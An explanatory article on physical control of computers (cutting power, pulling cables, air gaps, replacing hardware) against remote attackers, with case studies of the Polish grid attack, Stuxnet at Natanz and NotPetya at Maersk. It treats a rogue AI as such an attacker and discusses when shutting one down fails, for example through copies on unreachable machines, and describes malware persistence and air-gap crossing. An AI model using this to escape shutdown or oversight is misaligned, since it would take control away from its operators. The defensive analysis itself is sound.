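# Physical control of hardware as a defence against remote attackers

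## What physical control takes from a remote attacker

Physical control of a computer is the ability of people on site to power it off, unplug it, isolate it, seize it or replace it without using its software. In computer security it matters mostly as a defence against remote attackers, meaning those that act only over networks and have nobody at the target site. Criminals who extort companies usually work this way. A rogue AI, meaning an AI system acting outside the control of the people who run it and against their intentions, would be in the same position.

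Confidence in physical control usually rests on the fact that someone can switch a computer off. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) accepts this argument for a model running on known hardware, but points out that it depends on people noticing the danger in time, tracing it to machines they can reach, and stopping those machines without causing something worse. The same conditions apply to a human intruder on an office network.

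### What the attacker needs

A remote attacker needs a running machine, a connection to it, and a foothold. The connection carries commands in and stolen data out. A foothold is any code, account or credential that lets the attacker return after an interruption. Examples are a program on the disk that starts when the machine does, and a copied password, which may be stored elsewhere.

An attack on a Polish heat and power plant that supplies nearly half a million customers had each of these. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, one of Poland's national incident response teams, the attacker came in through the plant's own remote access gateway, using accounts protected only by a password. A program on one workstation inside the network opened a tunnel back to a server the attacker controlled. As footholds, the attacker held privileged accounts across the plant's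 Windows network. In July 2025 someone had also copied the plant's entire account database, though CERT Polska could not fully confirm that this was the same intruder. On 29 December 2025 the attacker tried to destroy the data on the plant's computers, but security software on the machines blocked the attempt.

### Four acts and what each removes

Powering off a machine stops all code running on it. It also erases anything stored only in working memory, which, unlike a disk, loses its contents without power. Some attackers keep their code only in memory to leave fewer traces, and a power cut can be enough to remove it.

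Firestarter, a backdoor that infects Cisco firewalls, can survive a restart through software but not the sudden loss of power. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA (2026), published an analysis of it in April with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. According to Cisco Talos, the manufacturer's research group, the backdoor sits in the memory of the firewall's core process while the device runs, and leaves no file of its own on the disk. When an administrator restarts the device through software, the system first signals its programs to finish. On that signal, Firestarter writes itself to disk and adds itself to the list of things the device runs at startup. Once it is running again, it restores the original list and deletes the file. If someone pulls the power cord, no signal arrives and Firestarter writes nothing to disk.

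The National Law Review reports that CISA advises unplugging every power source, including redundant supplies, for at least a minute. Installing Cisco's security patch closes the vulnerability the attacker used but does not remove a backdoor already in place. Talos says that wiping the device and reinstalling its software also works, and that on some models an administrator can kill the malicious process by hand before restarting, so the title of Help Net Security's *New Cisco firewall malware can only be killed by pulling the plug* slightly overstates the case.

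Powering off a machine erases its memory, which may be the best record of what the attacker did. An archived CISA tip therefore advises copying the memory first, then pulling the plug from the wall instead of shutting down normally, which can itself destroy forensic data.

Disconnection means cutting a machine or network off from others, by cable or by network settings, while it may keep running. It stops the attacker from sending commands or stealing data over the network, but it does not remove or stop code already on the machine. Disconnecting can also trigger damage. NIST's *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide*, a US government manual from 2012 that NIST has since replaced, describes a malicious program that periodically checks whether it can reach another computer and overwrites or encrypts the whole disk when the check fails.

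A remote attacker with administrator rights can also undo a disconnection made through settings, but can't reconnect a pulled cable. The attacker who struck the Polish heat plant hit at least 30 wind and solar farms on the same day. At those farms one device served as both firewall and remote access gateway, and the attacker had administrator rights on it. Many of the farms had divided their internal networks into zones, but CERT Polska points out that an intruder with those rights could have rewritten the rules that kept the zones apart.

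An air gap is the absence of any network link between a system and the outside, so that people have to carry data in. A remote attacker can't connect to the system and must find a person or device that crosses the gap. The defender also has to work without a connection every day, even when no one is attacking. The substations at the Polish wind and solar farms normally have no staff, and operators run them remotely. To air-gap one, the owner would have to send people there.

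Seizing or replacing hardware removes what the attacker has stored on it. Cutting the power or disconnecting the machine leaves the disk unchanged, so a foothold on it works again as soon as the machine goes back into service. Taking the disk away, or wiping it and rebuilding from a clean copy, removes that foothold. Malicious code in firmware, the low-level software held in chips on the circuit board, can survive a disk replacement, and the defender may then have to replace the board or the whole machine. A password the attacker has copied still works after that, which is why NIST lists changing passwords alongside rebuilding systems among the steps of recovery.

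### What none of them undoes

Physical control of the hardware can't retrieve data that the attacker has already copied. NIST's guide sorts incidents by how much effort recovery takes, and its last category is "Not Recoverable", with sensitive data stolen and posted publicly as the example. The organisation can then only investigate, warn the people affected and try to prevent a repeat.

Taking control of one machine does not stop copies running elsewhere. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, stopping one instance of an AI system stops the wider activity only if the other instances depend on it or someone can interrupt them too. The same is true of ordinary malware that has spread to a second building. Files that the attacker has destroyed can be recovered only if the owner kept a backup out of the attacker's reach. These losses grow with time, so a defender who takes the right action late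 may save very little.

### One attacker, many sites

If someone on site unplugs a cable, a remote attacker cannot plug it back in. The attacker has to wait for someone to reconnect it or persuade someone to do so. Skill does not help much, and a hundred times the computing power would make no difference.

When there are many machines, the remote attacker has the advantage. In October 2023 an unknown attacker disabled more than 600,000 home and small-office routers in 72 hours. OODA Loop (2024) identifies them as routers of the US internet provider Windstream and says the attacker used a malicious firmware update. Researchers at the telecom company Lumen Technologies, which uncovered the attack, found many of the routers "permanently inoperable" (IT Brew, 2024), so they had to be replaced. A technician who replaced eight routers a day would need 75,000 working days to replace 600,000. A provider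 can post new routers instead, but then each customer has to install one.

The Polish attacker also operated at scale. The destruction at the wind and solar farms was at least partly automated and went through each site's devices in order of network address. When the automation failed on one device, it skipped the rest in that part of the network. The attacker loaded corrupted firmware onto some controllers, which then restarted endlessly, and deleted the system files of others. The farms kept generating electricity, but the grid operators lost contact with them. The attacker also reset small communication devices at each site, changed their passwords and gave them an unreachable network address. CERT Polska thinks the attacker changed the passwords and addresses to delay recovery. Nobody can restore a device with an unreachable address over the network, so someone has to repair it on site.

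### The four tests

Physical control works in a given case if defenders can find the right machine, reach it, act in time, and manage without it. These four conditions are close to those that Sienicki and Sienicki attach to shutdown. They also overlap with NIST's criteria for choosing how to contain an incident, which include possible damage, loss of service, and the time and resources a measure takes.

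In an invented case, a firm of 40 people keeps its shared files on one server in a locked cupboard. Someone abroad has stolen the administrator's password, logged in through the firm's remote access gateway and begun copying 200 gigabytes of files over a line that sends 100 megabits a second.

Finding the machine looks easy because there is only one, but it is harder to notice the intrusion and to establish that it has not spread beyond the server. If the administrator used the same password for the backup system and the firm's online email, the attacker may be in those too, and the email runs on a provider's machines that nobody at the firm can touch. CERT Polska found signs of suspicious activity at the heat plant going back several months before the attack. It also describes using the same accounts and passwords at several sites as common practice in the industry, so one stolen password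 may give access to many sites.

Reaching the server takes a minute if the person with the cupboard key is in the building, but it may take hours on a Saturday night. If the firm had rented space on a provider's computer instead, the server would have no plug of its own, and the firm would depend on the provider's staff or a button on the provider's website to shut it down. Shutting down a system is harder when it runs on many machines or on distant ones. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, told USA Today that cutting off an AI in a single building "could be trivially easy", while doing so worldwide might mean shutting down the internet.

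At that line speed the copying takes about four and a half hours. Pulling the network cable after one hour limits the attacker to 45 gigabytes, but after five hours the attacker already has everything. Deleting the files would take the attacker far less time than copying them. Part of the delay in disconnecting is the time someone takes to decide. NIST suggests trying the next manager up if the person responsible has not answered after a brief wait, perhaps 15 minutes, and notes that these decisions are much easier for an organisation that has settled them beforehand. It also warns that leaving an intruder in place to watch what they do is dangerous, because the intruder may gain more access or break into other systems meanwhile.

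Forty people would be without their files during the rebuild. If that takes two days, the firm loses up to 80 working days, perhaps fewer if people can get on with other things. Most firms would accept this to protect their client records if they knew that a theft was under way. But if the only evidence is one odd login, a manager may well choose to wait.

If the firm does act, it first pulls the network cable, which stops the copying and leaves the memory intact for investigators. The risk is that a program like the one in NIST's example would then start wiping the disk. Cutting the power first would prevent that but lose the memory. Nobody can know in advance which is right, but a firm with good backups can accept the risk of pulling the cable. The firm then copies the memory, unplugs the server, and copies the disks from another computer so that nothing on them runs. Finally, it rebuilds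 the server from a backup older than the break-in and changes every password the administrator ever used, because otherwise the attacker could log in to the rebuilt server the same afternoon. None of these steps can undo the theft of the files copied in the first hour.

### Switches that are really software

Some controls look physical but are not. One test is whether the control would still work if the attacker held every password on the network. Pulling a plug would still work, but many of the switches in a modern server room would not.

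The most widespread example is the baseboard management controller, a separate processor on a server's circuit board that administrators use to monitor temperatures, read logs and turn the server on and off remotely. It works independently of the operating system and, as CISA (2023) warned in joint guidance with the National Security Agency, allows remote control even when the system is shut down. SecurityWeek's *CISA, NSA Share Guidance on Hardening Baseboard Management Controllers* adds that the server must still be plugged into a live outlet. An attacker may therefore be able to turn a server back on after an administrator has shut it down. Many servers also have a separate network socket for this controller, so a defender who unplugs only the main network cable leaves the controller connected.

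The controllers have had serious flaws. In March 2025 the security firm Eclypsium disclosed one in MegaRAC, AMI's controller software, that lets a remote attacker bypass the login. According to The Hacker News (2025), the flaw has the maximum severity score, 10.0, and an attacker could use it to control the server, install ransomware, tamper with firmware, and ruin components on the circuit board, which someone would then have to repair or replace by hand. In June 2025 CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. It was the first flaw in such a controller to be listed there, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*. The entry in the US vulnerability database, NIST's *CVE-2024-54085*, directs operators to apply the maker's fixes or, if there are none, to stop using the product.

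Networked power strips have the same weakness. Staff can cut the current to a single socket from a web page, but anyone who can log in to the page can restore it. Electronic door locks add a different problem, because they can keep defenders from reaching the machine. A lock that checks each badge against a central server may stop opening when an attacker or an ordinary fault takes down the network, as reportedly happened to Facebook's staff during its 2021 outage. The cheapest remedy is an ordinary metal key that someone on each shift knows where to find.

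## Natanz: attacking a plant with no outside connection

Iran's main uranium enrichment plant is at Natanz, where thousands of centrifuges spin uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the isotope needed for reactors and bombs. The plant's control systems have no internet connection. Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, was built to cross that air gap and probably damaged about a thousand centrifuges. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, but neither has acknowledged involvement.

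### How the code got in

Industrial controllers, small computers without a screen or keyboard, run the plant's valves and motors. Engineers program them from ordinary Windows computers, often laptops, using Siemens software called Step 7. Stuxnet reached the controllers through these laptops, which have to connect to the controllers and need files from elsewhere.

The control-system security consultant Ralph Langner (2013) describes two main versions of Stuxnet in *To Kill a Centrifuge*. In *Stuxnet 0.5*, McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues trace the older one to November 2007. It spread only through infected project files for Siemens's Step 7 software. Someone had to open such a file in that software, so the attackers had to get it onto an engineer's laptop or a USB stick the engineer would use. The 2009 version copied itself across local networks and onto USB sticks, and could infect Windows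 computers that had no Siemens software. Langner suggests that by then the attackers had either lost their direct route to authorised staff or wanted to attack a system installed by other firms, which they could not reach directly.

Every copy of Stuxnet keeps a list of the computers it has passed through. Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* used these lists to trace 12,000 infections back to ten starting points in five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. At one organisation the same USB stick infected three computers. The dossier labels its account of the rest of the route as speculation. In that account, a contractor or insider brought the code in, knowingly or not. It then spread through the internal network, and a USB stick finally carried it to a laptop that was never connected to an untrusted network. Langner also thinks that contractors brought it in on their own laptops and USB sticks.

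The first of these infections occurred on 23 June 2009, about 12 hours after the attackers finished building that version. The worst breakage at the plant came five to seven months later, between November 2009 and late January 2010. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, a report for a Washington institute that follows nuclear programmes, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) suggest the code could have taken months to reach the control systems. The attackers had to wait until somebody plugged an infected USB stick into a computer that could pass the code to those systems.

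### The reported insider

Press reports later described a person who carried the code into the plant. Zetter and Modderkolk (2019), in *How a Secret Dutch Mole Aided the U.S.-Israeli Stuxnet Cyberattack on Iran*, reported for Yahoo News that the CIA and Israel's Mossad had asked the Dutch intelligence service AIVD for help in 2004. In their account, an Iranian engineer working for the AIVD entered Natanz as a mechanic for a front company, supplied data about the plant and later delivered the virus. According to SC Media's *Dutch agency recruited Iranian mole to help U.S. and Israel plant Stuxnet*, he either used a USB stick himself or infected a plant engineer's computer. The story relies on four unnamed intelligence sources.

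In January 2024 Modderkolk reported in the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant that the man was instead Erik van Sabben, a Dutchman who worked in Dubai and had an Iranian wife (recounted in Iran International's *New Revelations Shed More Light On Sabotage Of Iran Nuclear Program*). The newspaper thought the malware had probably come in a water pump that van Sabben installed, but could not say whether he knew about it (NL Times has an English summary). OODA Loop notes that the delivery method remains unconfirmed and that experts disagree about it.

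The claim about the pump is hard to reconcile with the technical analyses. According to Langner, an infected controller holds only the code that attacks the machinery and nothing that could infect a computer, so a pump would have helped only if a laptop or a project file came with it. It is easier to believe the general claim that someone with access carried the code in around 2007, because the version of that time could not travel by itself. That claim also fits what Langner had inferred from the code six years before the first report. But the same journalist worked on both reports, so neither is independent confirmation of the other, and they identify the man differently.

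### Writing every decision in advance

The attackers at Natanz had no live connection to the plant, so they could not look around, try things or change course during the attack. They had to build everything needed for the sabotage into the program itself.

The older version targeted the valves that protect a cascade, which at Natanz was a group of 164 centrifuges joined by pipes. The code monitored the process until a specific combination of conditions occurred. It then recorded 21 seconds of sensor readings and replayed them in a loop, so that operators in the control room saw normal operation. Meanwhile it closed valves at both ends of the cascade while gas kept flowing in, and the pressure rose. The code stopped the attack before the damage became catastrophic, probably based on readings from vibration sensors. The attackers had to decide all of this, including when to stop, before they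 released the code.

The attackers needed detailed knowledge of the plant. Some of it was not available to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visit regularly but did not know which devices set the speed of the centrifuge motors. The attackers also had to test their work. Langner argues that they must have had a working copy of a cascade running on real uranium gas, since empty centrifuges respond differently to changes in pressure and speed. Symantec estimates that the 2009 version may have taken five to ten core developers six months, plus testers and managers. The attackers also used four Windows flaws that Microsoft had not yet patched and two stolen certificates that made the code look like legitimate drivers.

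An attack planned in advance can fail when the target changes. Iran changed the number of centrifuges and stages in its cascades, which according to Langner would have made the valve attack useless. The 2009 version attacked only if it found enough frequency converters, which control motor speed, from two makers, one Finnish and one Iranian. Iran had also bought converters from several other suppliers, which Albright and colleagues mention as one possible reason why a large section of the plant showed no obvious damage. A human intruder with live access could have noticed the unfamiliar equipment and adjusted.

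The attackers also learned little about the results. Infected computers with an internet connection sent their names, addresses and some configuration data to the attackers' servers, but the isolated machines could not. In August 2010 Iran's telecommunications provider blocked access to those servers, and on 22 August Symantec noticed that reports of new infections from Iran had stopped. The block cut off most of what the attackers could still see and change, but it did not stop the code already in the plant.

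The attackers also could not have called the attack off. Stuxnet could uninstall itself, but Langner found nothing in it that would disable the code on an infected controller. Only the plant's own engineers could do that, by reloading the controllers from a clean computer. He thought this would have been simple, because searching for a single file name would have shown whether a computer was clean. Iran's engineers had access to every machine throughout, but they failed one of the four tests, finding the right machine, because they had no reason to suspect their controllers.

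The attackers also lost their secrecy by making the malware spread without a willing carrier. Someone submitted the older version to VirusTotal, a website that checks files for malware, in 2007, and no antivirus company understood what it was. The self-copying version travelled with contractors to their other clients and onwards through company networks. A small Belarusian antivirus firm reported it in June 2010, and by late September Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60% of them in Iran.

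### What the plant lost

The 2009 version sped the rotors up from their normal 63,000 revolutions per minute towards 84,600 for 15 minutes. About a month later it slowed them almost to a stop and brought them back up, which took 50 minutes. Both changes can break a rotor. The slowdown can do so because the rotor passes through speeds at which it vibrates.

Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, according to Albright and colleagues, who worked from the IAEA's quarterly reports. That was about 11.5% of the 8,692 installed at the November 2009 peak. Officials close to the IAEA put the normal failure rate at up to 10% a year, so the plant lost roughly as many centrifuges in a few months as it would normally lose in a bad year. The problems were concentrated in one section, where Iran had disconnected 11 of 18 cascades by February 2010.

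The link to Stuxnet is strong but circumstantial. One attack sequence returns the motors to 1,064 hertz, which a government official had told the institute in 2008 was the normal frequency for Iran's centrifuges. In November 2010 President Ahmadinejad said that software had caused problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges". But the institute could not confirm that the plant used either of the two makes of frequency converter that the code checks for. It called Stuxnet a reasonable explanation and listed the open questions.

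Analysts dispute whether the damage delayed Iran's programme. Albright and colleagues concluded that Stuxnet failed if it was meant to destroy all the centrifuges, but may have succeeded for a while if it was meant to break fewer and slow the work unnoticed. Langner thinks the attackers held back on purpose. He estimates that Stuxnet delayed the programme by two years, and that destroying all the running centrifuges at once would have delayed it no longer, because in the summer of 2010 Iran had about 4,000 running and another 5,000 in stock.

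Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, found the evidence of the worm's impact circumstantial and inconclusive. She argued that the 2009 version was neither very effective nor well timed and may even have helped Iran. According to *Stuxnet May Have Strengthened Iran's Nuclear Capabilities*, Datamation's article on her paper, production rose in the year after Iran allegedly discovered the attack, and the attack exposed weaknesses that Iran might otherwise have missed. Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium also grew over the longer run, from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, the Cato Institute reports.

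Albright's institute found that output rose during the months when the centrifuges were failing, but Iran might have produced more without the attack, so the rise does not rule out a delay. The institute also found that the plant afterwards needed more uranium gas for the same output, though it could not say whether Stuxnet was the reason. The evidence fits the view of Jon Lindsay, a political scientist quoted by Cato, that the attack at best slowed enrichment temporarily. Langner's estimate of two years looks like the upper end of the likely delay. McDonald and colleagues found signs that Stuxnet was in development as early as November 2005, so the attackers spent about four years on the project before the main breakage, and Iran could make up the loss from its stock of spares.

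### Other attacks across air gaps

Stuxnet is the best-documented attack of this kind. The security company ESET (2021) counted 17 publicly known sets of malware built to work across an air gap, some of them 15 years apart. All 17 crossed the gap on USB drives, which a person had to carry.

In most of the 17 frameworks, the person carrying the USB drive did not need to know it was infected. The attackers first infect an office computer with an internet connection, for instance through an email attachment. When someone inserts a USB drive, the malware copies malicious code onto it, and an employee later takes the drive to an isolated machine during normal work. In rarer cases, ESET found no internet-connected computer involved, which suggests that an operator or collaborator on site prepared the drive and retrieved the stolen data. Vumetric's *Researches Detail 17 Malicious Frameworks Used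 to Attack Air-Gapped Networks* (2021) names three frameworks for which the attackers had to prepare their own drives: Brutal Kangaroo, EZCheese and ProjectSauron. If that list is complete, an attacker with nobody on site could have run the other 14 by relying on employees who did not know they were carrying malware.

Even then the attacker has little control. About half of the 17 can only send information out, so the attacker can't update the malware or give it new instructions once it is inside. Most of the others accept just a few commands, such as stealing files whose names match a pattern. ESET classes all 17 as spying tools, and found sabotage functions in at least one.

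Researchers, most prominently Mordechai Guri at Ben-Gurion University in Israel, have demonstrated many ways to get data out of an isolated computer without a USB drive. ESET found no confirmed case of an attacker using any of these methods. But security companies discover much of the malware they know about through reports that their products send from customers' machines, and isolated machines send none. Several of the 17 that ESET counted were active for years before anyone exposed them, so there may be others that nobody has found, and they may not all use USB drives.

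The pattern held in a later case. ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024) describes an espionage group that attacked isolated systems with two different sets of tools. The targets were a South Asian embassy in Belarus in 2019 and a European Union government body from May 2022 to March 2024, according to Help Net Security's *GoldenJackal APT group breaches air-gapped systems in Europe*. Once the group's GoldenDealer program is running on an isolated computer, it can launch new code from a USB drive without the user clicking on anything, but someone still has to plug the drive in. In the EU attack, the group used some infected computers to collect files, some to pass on commands and some to send the stolen data out.

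### Why gaps erode

An isolated system still needs new software, repairs and data, and bringing in any of these means crossing the gap. More than 75% of the malware sets in ESET's review relied on malicious shortcut files or on Windows automatically running programs from a USB drive. Microsoft fixed more than ten critical flaws in the handling of shortcut files in the decade before the review. A connected computer can download such a fix at once, but an isolated one has to wait until somebody brings it in, often on a USB drive. An operator who skips the update to avoid this extra trip across the gap leaves the flaw open.

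Maintenance brings outside contractors into a plant. Langner argues that almost every industrial or military facility of any size depends on contractors, many of them very good engineers with poor computer security. Their work requires them to connect their laptops directly to the most sensitive equipment. Few guards checking a contractor's identity and badge would notice an infected file on the laptop.

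A plant loses its air gap whenever it opens an internet connection for remote support, even for one afternoon. Many companies let suppliers into their internal networks through encrypted connections over the internet, and Langner uses these to explain how Stuxnet moved between continents without spreading at random online. *Air-Gapped* (Nguyen, 2026), a paper for the cybersecurity training organisation SANS, describes how modern designs treat isolation as an objective that operators have to keep meeting rather than a fixed condition.

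Langner is scathing about the emphasis on air gaps after Stuxnet, which he takes as a sign that people had not understood the attack. He is right that the gap did not keep the code out, but it forced the attackers to gather inside knowledge, build a test plant and commit to a plan they could not revise. His own analysis is the best evidence of this. How much a gap hinders attackers depends on the target. Natanz was a one-off design, whereas power stations, substations and chemical plants use similar control systems from a handful of suppliers. An attacker could buy the same equipment, test the code at leisure and use it at many sites, so the need to plan ahead would protect an ordinary substation much less than it protected Natanz.

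Whatever the target, an attacker with nobody on site cannot choose the day the USB drive goes in. If the malware crashes or the equipment is not what the attacker expected, the attacker may find out only when someone carries a drive back out, if at all. Once the engineers find the malware, they can rebuild the laptops, reload the controllers and refuse drives from outside, and the attacker cannot stop them over a network. The attacker would then need another carrier to get back in.

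## Maersk in 2017: pulling cables while the malware spreads

Stuxnet took months to reach the centrifuges because people had to carry it there. On 27 June 2017, the NotPetya malware spread within minutes through the office network of Maersk, the Danish company that was then the world's largest container shipping firm. Maersk's staff had physical access to the machines and pulled the plugs, but the company still lost nearly all its Windows computers.

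### One computer in Odessa

NotPetya was a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine without anyone's help. The attackers took over the update server of Linkos Group, a small software firm in Kyiv, and sent the worm out in an ordinary update to its accounting program, M.E.Doc. The program is close to compulsory for companies that file taxes in Ukraine. Infected computers showed a demand for $300 in bitcoin, like ransomware, but paying would not have restored the files. In 2018 the United States, Britain and three allied governments blamed the Russian military.

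Andy Greenberg, a Wired journalist who investigated the attack for about nine months, said on the podcast *Darknet Diaries* that he knew of only one Maersk computer with M.E.Doc installed, in the company's Odessa office.

The worm could spread from there in two ways. One was EternalBlue, a hacking tool that the US National Security Agency had built and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had leaked. It let an attacker run code on a Windows machine without a password. Microsoft had already released a patch, and according to Adam Banks, Maersk's technology chief, the company had installed it.

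The worm's other way of spreading worked on patched machines too. Windows kept the login details of recent users in working memory, where a tool called Mimikatz could read them. The worm used these details to log in to other computers, where it found more. Banks explains in Computer Weekly's *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk’s tech chief* that this was so damaging because the first details the worm stole belonged to a domain administrator, whose account had power over the whole Windows network. The day before the attack, the administrator had logged in to the machine running M.E.Doc to make an inventory of it, because it was due to move to the cloud. The login details stayed in memory after the administrator logged off. Rhysider says Mimikatz recovers the details of everyone who has logged in since the last restart, so restarting the machine after the inventory would probably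 have cleared the administrator's.

Banks said that the worm infected 55,000 PCs and 7,000 servers within seven minutes, then ran out of machines to infect. Andy Powell, who became Maersk's head of security a year after the attack, also said that most of the damage took seven minutes, according to Dark Reading's *Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated Several Unnamed US firms*. The Daily Swig's *Serendipity intervened to rescue world’s largest shipping conglomerate in 2017*, a report of the same talk, says that the network was crippled in seven minutes and most of the damage was done within an hour. Both versions could be true, because the worm encrypted a computer's disk only after making it restart, some time after infection. Both men were speaking at conferences two years later, and neither report explains how Maersk measured the time.

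### Running for the cables

At the Copenhagen headquarters, Greenberg says, staff watched screens go black one after another. Administrators ran down the corridors and into meetings to unplug computers. They had to jump over the turnstiles, which had stopped working.

Banks was at a company photo shoot on the waterfront when the operations centre in Britain called. Parts of the business had not started work when they should have, and people elsewhere were suddenly logging off. He checked whether a public holiday or bad weather could explain it, then ordered staff to shut down the entire network, starting with Copenhagen. The shutdown took six to eight hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025*, a report of a talk he gave eight years later. Once everyone had left the building, a support team checked the PCs, found that eight of 3,492 worked, and unplugged any that were switched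 off, presumably so that nobody would start them again.

Unplugging computers one by one is slow. Even if nothing went wrong, twenty people each unplugging three machines a minute would need 58 minutes for the Copenhagen office alone. Switching off the equipment that connects a floor or a building is much faster, but it also cuts off services the defenders need. Maersk's telephones ran over the same network and did not work. Banks sent his assistant to write phone numbers on paper and some of his security analysts to a nearby café to find out what was happening.

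It isn't possible to say how many machines the unplugging saved. Banks said that 55,000 PCs were infected and 49,000 laptops destroyed. The difference might be machines that someone cut off in time, or it might be loose counting, since in the same talk he gave 7,000 infected servers and a total of 6,200 servers. *Delivering sustainable transformation*, by Deloitte, which worked on the rebuild, says that the malware infected more than 60,000 PCs. If the seven-minute figure is roughly right, the shutdown order came too late for almost all of them. Powell thought that Maersk could not have prevented the attack but could have contained it better.

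At least one organisation seems to have disconnected in time. Pavlo Bondarenko, an administrator at Ukraine's Health Ministry, decided early in the day to take the ministry's network offline, and Greenberg thinks this probably spared it terrible damage. Many other Ukrainian organisations shut down their networks, but usually after the worm had reached most of their systems. The ministry had to disconnect before it knew whether it would be hit, a choice that several British companies faced in 2025.

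### The race in numbers

A simple model shows how little time there is. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a network has 50,000 machines, that one is infected at the start, and that the number of infected machines doubles every 30 seconds. Growth slows later on, because more and more of the worm's attempts reach machines that it already has. The standard formula for this is logistic growth:

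N(t) = K / (1 + (K − 1) × 2^(−t/T))

N(t) is the number of infected machines after time t, K is the number of machines the worm can reach, and T is the doubling time at the start. Solving for the time at which a share f of the machines is infected gives

t = T × log₂((K − 1) × f / (1 − f))

For 1% of the machines, the expression inside the logarithm is about 505, so the worm needs nine doublings, or 4.5 minutes. It infects half the machines after 15.6 doublings, or just under eight minutes, and 99% after 11 minutes. If the first warning comes when 500 machines are down, the defenders have a little over three minutes before half the company's machines are infected.

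Whether people can pull cables in time depends on the worm's doubling time. The last column of the table below is the time defenders have if they notice the worm when it has infected 1% of their machines and want to lose no more than 10%.

| Doubling time | 1% infected after | Half infected after | Time from 1% to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 4.5 minutes | 8 minutes | under 2 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 45 minutes | 1 hour 18 minutes | 17 minutes |
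| 30 minutes | 4.5 hours | 8 hours | 1 hour 44 minutes |
| 2 hours | 18 hours | 31 hours | 7 hours |

If a worm doubled every five minutes, a company that could cut the links between its offices within 15 minutes would do well, but only if somebody had the authority to order it without a meeting. If the worm doubled every 30 minutes, the hour of unplugging in Copenhagen would be quick enough, since the infected share would grow from 1% to about 4%. Maersk's six to eight hours would have been fast enough only for a worm that doubled about every two hours.

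NotPetya infections probably doubled in less than the 30 seconds used in the illustration. Infecting 99% of 62,000 machines in seven minutes, roughly what Banks described, would require the number of infected machines to double every 19 seconds. The model is crude, because a worm with an administrator's password doesn't spread evenly, and real networks have slow links and computers that are switched off for the night. But no plausible correction would lengthen the spread from minutes to hours.

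Human intruders are usually much slower than this. When one stays for months, as seems to have happened at the Polish heat plant, defenders have plenty of time to pull a cable, but noticing the intruder is difficult.

The formula also suggests that making K smaller would work better than running faster. Banks guessed that the worm would have hit 400 to 500 machines instead of 55,000 if Maersk had made its administrators request access for a limited period rather than giving them permanent rights. Separating the offices' networks would have had a similar effect, because the worm could not have spread beyond Odessa. Maersk had 574 offices according to The Daily Swig, so 50,000 machines come to about 87 per office on average.

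Maersk later began using software that disconnects a suspicious device from the network before contacting its owner. When Bad Rabbit, a variant of NotPetya, infected a Maersk employee's computer in Russia through a news agency's website, it spread to no other device in the company, though Banks pointed out that the two attacks were not identical. An attacker with administrator rights may also be able to undo a disconnection made through settings, and NotPetya had those rights from the first machine. But nobody can pull enough cables in time to stop a worm this fast, so it makes sense to let software disconnect devices first and have people then make the disconnection permanent by hand.

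### The server that had no power

Maersk's worst loss was its domain controllers, the servers that hold a Windows network's accounts, passwords and permissions. Without them nobody can log in, and administrators have nothing to attach rebuilt machines to. Maersk had more than a hundred, each with a copy of the others' data, which protected against a fire or a broken disk but not against a worm that wiped every connected copy at once.

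Maersk also lost its online backups of the accounts data. Powell said that NotPetya was designed to destroy such backups. Systems that did not run Windows, including the mainframes and the main storage network, were unaffected, so other backups survived. However, the index to them was on an infected server.

One domain controller was intact because a power cut had taken it offline before the worm arrived. Greenberg, Banks and Powell agree about the power cut but not about where the server was. Greenberg places it in Ghana. He writes that the connection there was too slow to send the data to Britain and that the Ghanaian staff had no British visas, so they flew to Nigeria and handed the data to colleagues from London. Banks and Powell place the server in Lagos. Banks said that the power had been out for 48 hours and that the company jet collected the local administrator and the hard drive.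 The handover in Nigeria might explain the confusion, and Banks ran the recovery, which is a reason to prefer Lagos.

Banks estimated that this drive shortened the recovery by up to four weeks. In results reprinted in CILT(UK)'s *A.P. Møller*, Maersk put the cost of the attack at $250 million to $300 million, mostly in July and August. That averages about $30 million a week, so four more weeks could have cost over $100 million. Even with the drive, Maersk needed nine days to restore the accounts system. Powell thought this should take 24 hours, since nothing else can be repaired until it is done.

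A company can get the same protection on purpose. Banks recommends disconnecting online backups in a weekly rotation, so that one copy is always out of reach. The disconnected copy goes out of date, so the company might lose a week of password changes and new accounts, which is inconvenient but not catastrophic. The copy is safe only while it stays disconnected, and someone who plugs it in to check it during an attack can lose it in minutes. Banks said that doing this in the cloud was still an unsolved problem in 2019, because a cloud backup is fairly easy to disconnect but not to reconnect.

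### The rebuild and the bill

Disconnecting the network could not help machines that the worm had already encrypted. Microsoft broke the encryption, but only for one computer at a time. According to Rhysider, the first key took 22,000 hours of computing, and at that rate 49,000 machines would have needed more than a billion hours. Maersk decided to reinstall everything instead.

Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, told the World Economic Forum in January 2018 that the company had installed 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days, as ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack* reports. He said such a job would normally take at least six months, according to Supply Chain Dive. Deloitte says that rebuilding all of Maersk's technology took five weeks, and Banks said the business took three months to get fully back online. These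 figures can all be right if they describe different stages, in which case the ten days are best read as the time taken to get basic computers running again.

Much of the work had to be done by hand. Maersk planned to give staff a clean copy of Windows on USB sticks, but no shop stocked enough of them. It sent the files over the networks of Microsoft, IBM and Deloitte to those firms' local offices, where people copied them onto sticks. It also bought laptops from high street shops and trained sales staff to set up PCs. Banks said that 10,000 people from Deloitte and IBM joined his own 2,000. Deloitte puts its own team at just over 130, so either IBM supplied nearly all of the 10,000 or the figure is inexact.

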